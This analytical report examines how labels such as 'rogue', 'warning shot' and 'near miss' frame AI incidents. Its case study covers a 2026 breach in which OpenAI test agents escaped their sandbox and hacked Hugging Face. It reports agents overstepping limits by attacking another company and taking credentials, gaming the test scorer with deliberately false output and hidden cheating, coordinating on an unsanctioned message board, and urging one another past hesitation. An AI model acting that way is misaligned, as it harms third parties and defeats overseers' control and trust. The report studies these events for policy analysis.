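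AI developers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. People searching official records for incidents under one term may miss those filed under the other. A company might also wonder whether guidance on "super intelligence" applies to an ordinary chatbot.

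Nobody seems to have measured whether the new name, "super intelligence", changes how the public judges AI. Langer and colleagues' results suggest that it could, but the name might push opinion in either direction. People might trust a dosing recommendation more, and check it less carefully, if it came from a system called a "super intelligence". They might also find the name frightening and support stricter rules.

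This would be fairly easy to test, because the order changed the name without changing what it covers. The American and Chinese statements about incident notification are almost identical apart from this term, so researchers could show each version to a random half of a sample and ask how serious an incident it seemed to describe. Comparing agencies that have adopted "SI" with agencies that haven't would be less reliable, since a defence agency and a health agency differ in many other ways.

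### Warnings about extinction and concern for present harm

Some critics argue that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. If so, calling an incident a "warning shot", for example, could make people care less about the victims of ordinary failures.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the way news headlines describe AI changes how people judge its risks. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in the US and the UK, and published their plans beforehand. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

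In one experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harm. Overall, participants were considerably more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The experiment was much larger than Hou and colleagues', so it had a better chance of detecting a small effect.

This counts against the simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks. Government attention may still be limited in this way. A parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between biological weapons and biased recruitment software.

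### From survey answers to decisions

Participants in these experiments read for minutes, and the whole task in Hou and colleagues' study took 38 minutes on average, whereas the public hears the same few words for years. Repetition might make a small effect larger, or people might stop noticing a word such as "hallucination" once it becomes routine. Competing descriptions could also partly cancel out, since a newspaper reader may see one event described as "rogue AI" in the morning and a "configuration error" in the afternoon.

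The choices were also mostly imaginary. A player deciding whether to drive a pretend rover into a storm might win or lose a little money, but nobody's job is at risk. A hospital director deciding whether to keep using the dosing software has to consider patients, lawyers and the cost of replacing it. Those pressures might outweigh the effect of a label, although a busy director might also rely on the label to decide whether to read the report at all.

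Changes in opinion don't automatically change policy either. Suppose the word "rogue" raised support for stricter AI rules from 50% to 55%. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change, and legislators might still ignore it. But a label written into law has effects regardless of how people feel about it. For example, the EU's reporting deadlines apply to a "serious incident".

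The most useful experiment would therefore involve the people who decide what to report. It could follow *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario* (Cui, Rosoff and John, 2018), which described a near miss at a nuclear plant and varied its stated cause (a software failure, a cyberattack or an earthquake) and the explanation of what stopped it. Researchers could give hospital safety officers, company engineers and regulators the same account of an AI failure, vary whether it is called a "hazard", a "near miss" or a "control incident", and record who would report it, investigate it or switch the system off.

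## One event under many labels, the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says that the models obtained login credentials and limited private data, and that the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The same day, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, counts about 1,200 agents that shared ways to cheat, of which about 700 joined the attack.

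### How each scheme classifies the breach

The last column of the table gives the disputed fact or reading that could change each answer.

| Scheme | Classification | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably an AI incident | Hugging Face lost private data and had to pay for a clean-up, and financial loss counts as harm to property | Disputed reading: without a proven loss or a breach of rights, it might be only a hazard |
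| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | No known death, injury, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Disputed fact: whether the data included personal information. Disputed reading: whether the duty covers an unreleased model |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident | Nobody was hurt | Disputed reading: whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the law's sense |
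| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Not reportable | The law takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing for this breach, but a similar one in 2027 would raise the same question as in California |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Control incident | The agents broke explicit limits, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face | Disputed reading: whether an instruction to hack test software covered the attack |
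| Near miss | No for the break-in, arguably yes for something worse | The break-in happened, but a larger disaster did not | Which harm one has in mind, and how close it came |
| Warning shot | Yes as an alarming event, no as a limited disaster | It worried many people but killed nobody | Disputed reading: what the breach shows about future systems |

Whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach depends partly on which model was responsible. Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI says the main model was an internal one it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it earlier in July, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity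 to GPT-5.6 Sol. If that share is enough for Article 55 to apply, and the harm was serious, OpenAI may have owed a report. Herbosch argues that the Act did cover the breach.

OpenAI had briefed the European Commission by 31 July, according to The Financial Express. The formal report that TNW describes was about a different event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Hennis doubts that the report was necessary.

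#### The deception clause in California

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because nobody died or was injured and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason looks too broad. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The deception clause, which doesn't require an injury, is therefore the only part of the law that might plausibly have applied.

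Whether it did apply depends on what the agents were trying to do. Greenblatt reports that they worked on several ways to hide their cheating and that more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false output, which seems to support a report. But the false outputs the investigators saw were all easy-to-notice trials, and the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, only rarely humans. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring program is not the same as deceiving the company that runs it.

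The clause also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it harder to deny that this requirement is met.

OpenAI may have reported the incident to California anyway, but outsiders can't check because SB 53 keeps these reports confidential. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

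#### Told to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face

The October guidance fits the breach best, as one would expect given that three US agencies wrote it after a summer of such events. One could object that the agents did as they were told. Governance Intelligence quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, as saying that the AI "followed specific instructions based on the prompt".

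In the test, OpenAI had told the models to look for advanced ways to exploit software, but it had not told them to attack another company. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but still took part. Some other agents declined to join and called the plan unethical. This disagreement would be hard to explain if the prompt had simply ordered the attack.

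The agents also gave each other instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent told it to. As with the AI Security Institute's test, it is unclear whether such an agent acted "uninstructed". But no operator or attacker started the chain of instructions, so the breach as a whole still seems to qualify.

#### A near miss for what?

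Calling the breach a near miss makes sense only if one names a worse outcome. Booth's example is similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid. The Economist points out that Hugging Face is worth $4.5 billion and has its own cybersecurity team, so a smaller organisation might have suffered much more.

Aviation's method for grading close calls is based on which defences remained. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own staff and AI tools detected and stopped the intrusion there. By aviation's method, the breach came fairly close to becoming a larger intrusion into Hugging Face, because few defences were left. Calling it a near miss for a hospital disaster is much less justified,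 since no hospital was involved.

#### OpenAI's own risk levels

Fortune (2026) reported that, according to AI safety experts, the models might also have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's internal policy required the company to pause their development. Unlike the legal labels, which mostly require paperwork, this one would have had a more immediate effect.

OpenAI paused some training after the breach and took the internal model out of use. But in its August report, it said only that its later Astra models "may have" critical hacking capabilities. When a company decides both what the levels mean and whether its model has reached one, it has an obvious reason to hesitate before saying that the model has.

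### When the incident began

The breach also has no agreed start date. OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May, when an agent first left a message for other agents during training, to 19 July. METR and Redwood looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident. A database that used the longer period would record more agents, more affected systems and more missed chances to stop them.

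Labelling an earlier event a "security incident" may have made the breach harder to prevent. OpenAI opened the incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. Its security team blocked a known weakness and removed exposed credentials, and the tests later resumed. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these events among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

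OpenAI made almost the opposite choice with the German wiki. It called that event misalignment, so it did not at first treat it as a security incident. Each label correctly described only half of the problem. A record that allowed both might have brought security and misalignment specialists together sooner, though not if the people who saw the first signs had told nobody.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and other descriptions

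On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, it also called it a "warning shot" and said it "should never have occurred". The first description emphasizes how capable the models were. OpenAI admits more in the later ones, but "warning shot" also shifts attention from what OpenAI did in July to what anyone's models might do next.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If so, the breach was a warning mainly to outsiders, because OpenAI had already had several such warnings.

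The word "rogue" came mostly from the press. Scientific American used it in the headline *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, although OpenAI used the word in neither of its statements. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also said OpenAI had announced that its models had "gone rogue". *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) notes that the Bulletin published an analysis in September that blamed human decisions instead.

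Many critics had already made that argument:

- Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that "rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.
- Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said basic engineering practices could have prevented the breach.
- The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", and argued that breaking into servers is what such a test asks models to do.
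- Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the breach a "containment failure with the safeties turned off".
- J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called it a "foreseeable governance failure" in Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.

These critics agree that people were responsible, but their accounts point to different remedies. Guido's description suggests that OpenAI needs better test environments, which its own engineers could build. Branch wants Congress to require independent evaluations and incident reports, because voluntary improvements can be reversed.

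| Label | Who or what it blames | The remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Unprecedented cyber incident" | Nobody in particular | Stronger defences against hacking |
| "Warning shot" | The state of the technology, more than one company | Better safeguards across the industry, and perhaps slower development |
| "Rogue" | The model | Different training, or a reliable way to shut models down |
| "Escaped" | The model, or whoever built its enclosure | Better isolation |
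| "Containment failure" | OpenAI's engineers | Safer test environments |
| "Governance failure" | OpenAI's managers | Enforceable rules and outside inspection |
| "Crime" | Whoever the law holds responsible | Compulsory disclosure, and possibly prosecution |

#### Was it a crime?

New York legislator Alex Bores called the breach a "crime" when he argued that OpenAI should have been required to disclose it. But ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* says, "No hacker. No threat actor. No crime."

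Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that people would probably call the same intrusion "cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. It would also probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

That law generally applies only when someone knowingly or intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*. The model can't be a defendant. The word "crime" therefore describes what happened to Hugging Face better than it describes anything a prosecutor could easily prove against OpenAI.

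The programmer Simon Willison's phrase "accidental cyberattack" fits better because it conveys both the attack and the lack of intent (*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison, 2026). "Accidental" might still be too generous to OpenAI, which had missed warnings since May.

#### What the evidence supports about blame

OpenAI's own findings strongly support the critics who blame the company. OpenAI ran the models without many of the protections in its customers' versions. In a test after the breach, models were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when the company restored the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

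The test was also badly suited to models that rarely give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop safely when a task looks impossible.

But the models' behaviour matters too. Nobody asked them to cooperate with each other in secret or to attack Hugging Face. Higgins says the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", which doesn't fit either report. OpenAI says it had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments where this began, and Greenblatt calls their message board "unsanctioned".

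"Rogue" is still misleading if it suggests that the models had turned against OpenAI or wanted freedom. Greenblatt found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could trick it. The effort was pointless, because most of them already had the answer they needed and OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had got it. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly wrote that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had no high-level goal of its own, though he still considered the breach a wake-up call.

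Blaming the company and blaming the model also overlap, because OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI found that related forms of cheating became more common during training, and that the training then reinforced them. Fixing only the test environment would leave that tendency in place, but if engineers fixed only the training, they would be relying on the next model not to find another way out.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's failures comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation from their review, and Higgins is right to object. METR and Redwood took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is better supported than any account of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

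#### The suspicion of marketing

Some people suspected OpenAI of advertising how powerful its models were. One expert told Live Science that readers should "separate the technical evidence from the marketing narrative". Kate Klonick went further, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

OpenAI's account of the breach was probably not just advertising, although companies gain from seeming to own powerful technology. An advertisement would be unlikely to mention seven weeks of missed warnings, and Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own test. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the breach the clearest warning shot so far. Someone could agree and still think OpenAI described it in the most flattering way available.

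### The policy response, July to November

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists ten developments between 21 July and 23 October. Most are disclosures about AI agents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three more in September after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Only one entry leads with a government's action. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal a breach of a health statistics website.

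Three of the ten entries in the timeline concern events in May or June, before the Hugging Face breach. The timeline is therefore better evidence that companies, journalists and outside researchers started looking for incidents than that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July.

OpenAI's response is the easiest to attribute to the breach, because the company itself makes the connection. It tightened its test environments, extended its monitoring and paused its largest planned training run. In late September, it announced another pause in training its most advanced models, as Ortutay (2026) recorded in an earlier edition of the timeline. That announcement came a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, so later events evidently contributed to the second pause as well.

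Governments took several steps over the same months:

- **23 July:** A bill introduced in Congress would make leading AI developers keep a way to slow, pause or switch off their models, as Straight Arrow reported.
- **31 July:** European Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking.
- **2 August:** The Commission gained the power to inspect the most capable models and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.
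- **August:** Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.
- **September:** California's governor signed two laws on independent audits of AI, and the US and China agreed to notify each other about AI incidents.
- **16 October:** Three US agencies published their guidance on control incidents.
- **9 November:** France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed the Paris Call.

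#### How much the breach explains

The talks in Brussels, the attorneys general's letter and the subpoena were direct responses to the hacking. They were also the easiest steps on the list, since officials can ask a company for information without new legislation.

The AI Act had set the date for the Commission's new powers long before the breach, and an association of small technology firms called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence", Tech Policy Press reported. The breach may still affect how the Commission uses the powers, although the unit responsible had only 36 people, according to TNW.

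The shutdown bill appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Bills usually take longer than that to write, so its sponsors had probably drafted some of it already. If so, the breach would explain why they introduced the bill that week, but they would have wanted it before the disclosure.

In California, the breach probably helped bills already under way. In September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four of them, including the two that Governor Newsom signed, citing models that had escaped human control during tests. This is fairly good evidence of the breach's influence, but by then OpenAI had other reasons to want a better relationship with regulators, including the wiki and the attorneys general.

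People who wanted stricter rules cited different events, even within the same few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the breach that month as one of two developments that had convinced him the industry should slow down. The sponsors of a Senate bill on AI developers' duty of care instead cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted weapons research.

The October guidance is closer to the breach in content because it deals with agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, as happened in July. But by October the agencies could also draw on cases from Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI Security Institute. The breach's link to the US-China channel and the Paris Call is weaker still, because both cover many kinds of AI incident and involve governments with their own reasons to cooperate.

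#### How much the labels explain

OpenAI first used "warning shot" in an official report on 26 August. By then, the shutdown bill was before Congress, the Commission was talking to OpenAI, and the attorneys general had written their letter. OpenAI's use of the phrase can't have caused any of these responses, although others had used it in July.

The label "rogue" appeared early enough to have influenced the bill requiring an off switch, which is the most obvious remedy for a rogue AI. This is the best support for Klonick's worry about the wrong fixes. But someone who blamed OpenAI's managers could support the same bill, since a responsible company should be able to stop its own agents. The later measures fit the label less well. Audits and incident reports check what companies do, and the October guidance defines its terms by instructions and limits, without using "rogue" or "warning shot".

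It would be easier to separate the label's effect on government responses from the event's if governments had responded to similar breaches that had different names. Australia comes closest, because Albanese complained about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose the breach, and that complaint is about the company, whatever its agents are called.

Polls could show whether the breach changed public opinion only if pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 21 July. No such pair of polls seems to exist. The time for a second poll was also short, because Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days later. A poll taken in August would have measured the response to both companies, and perhaps to a summer of headlines about rogue AI.
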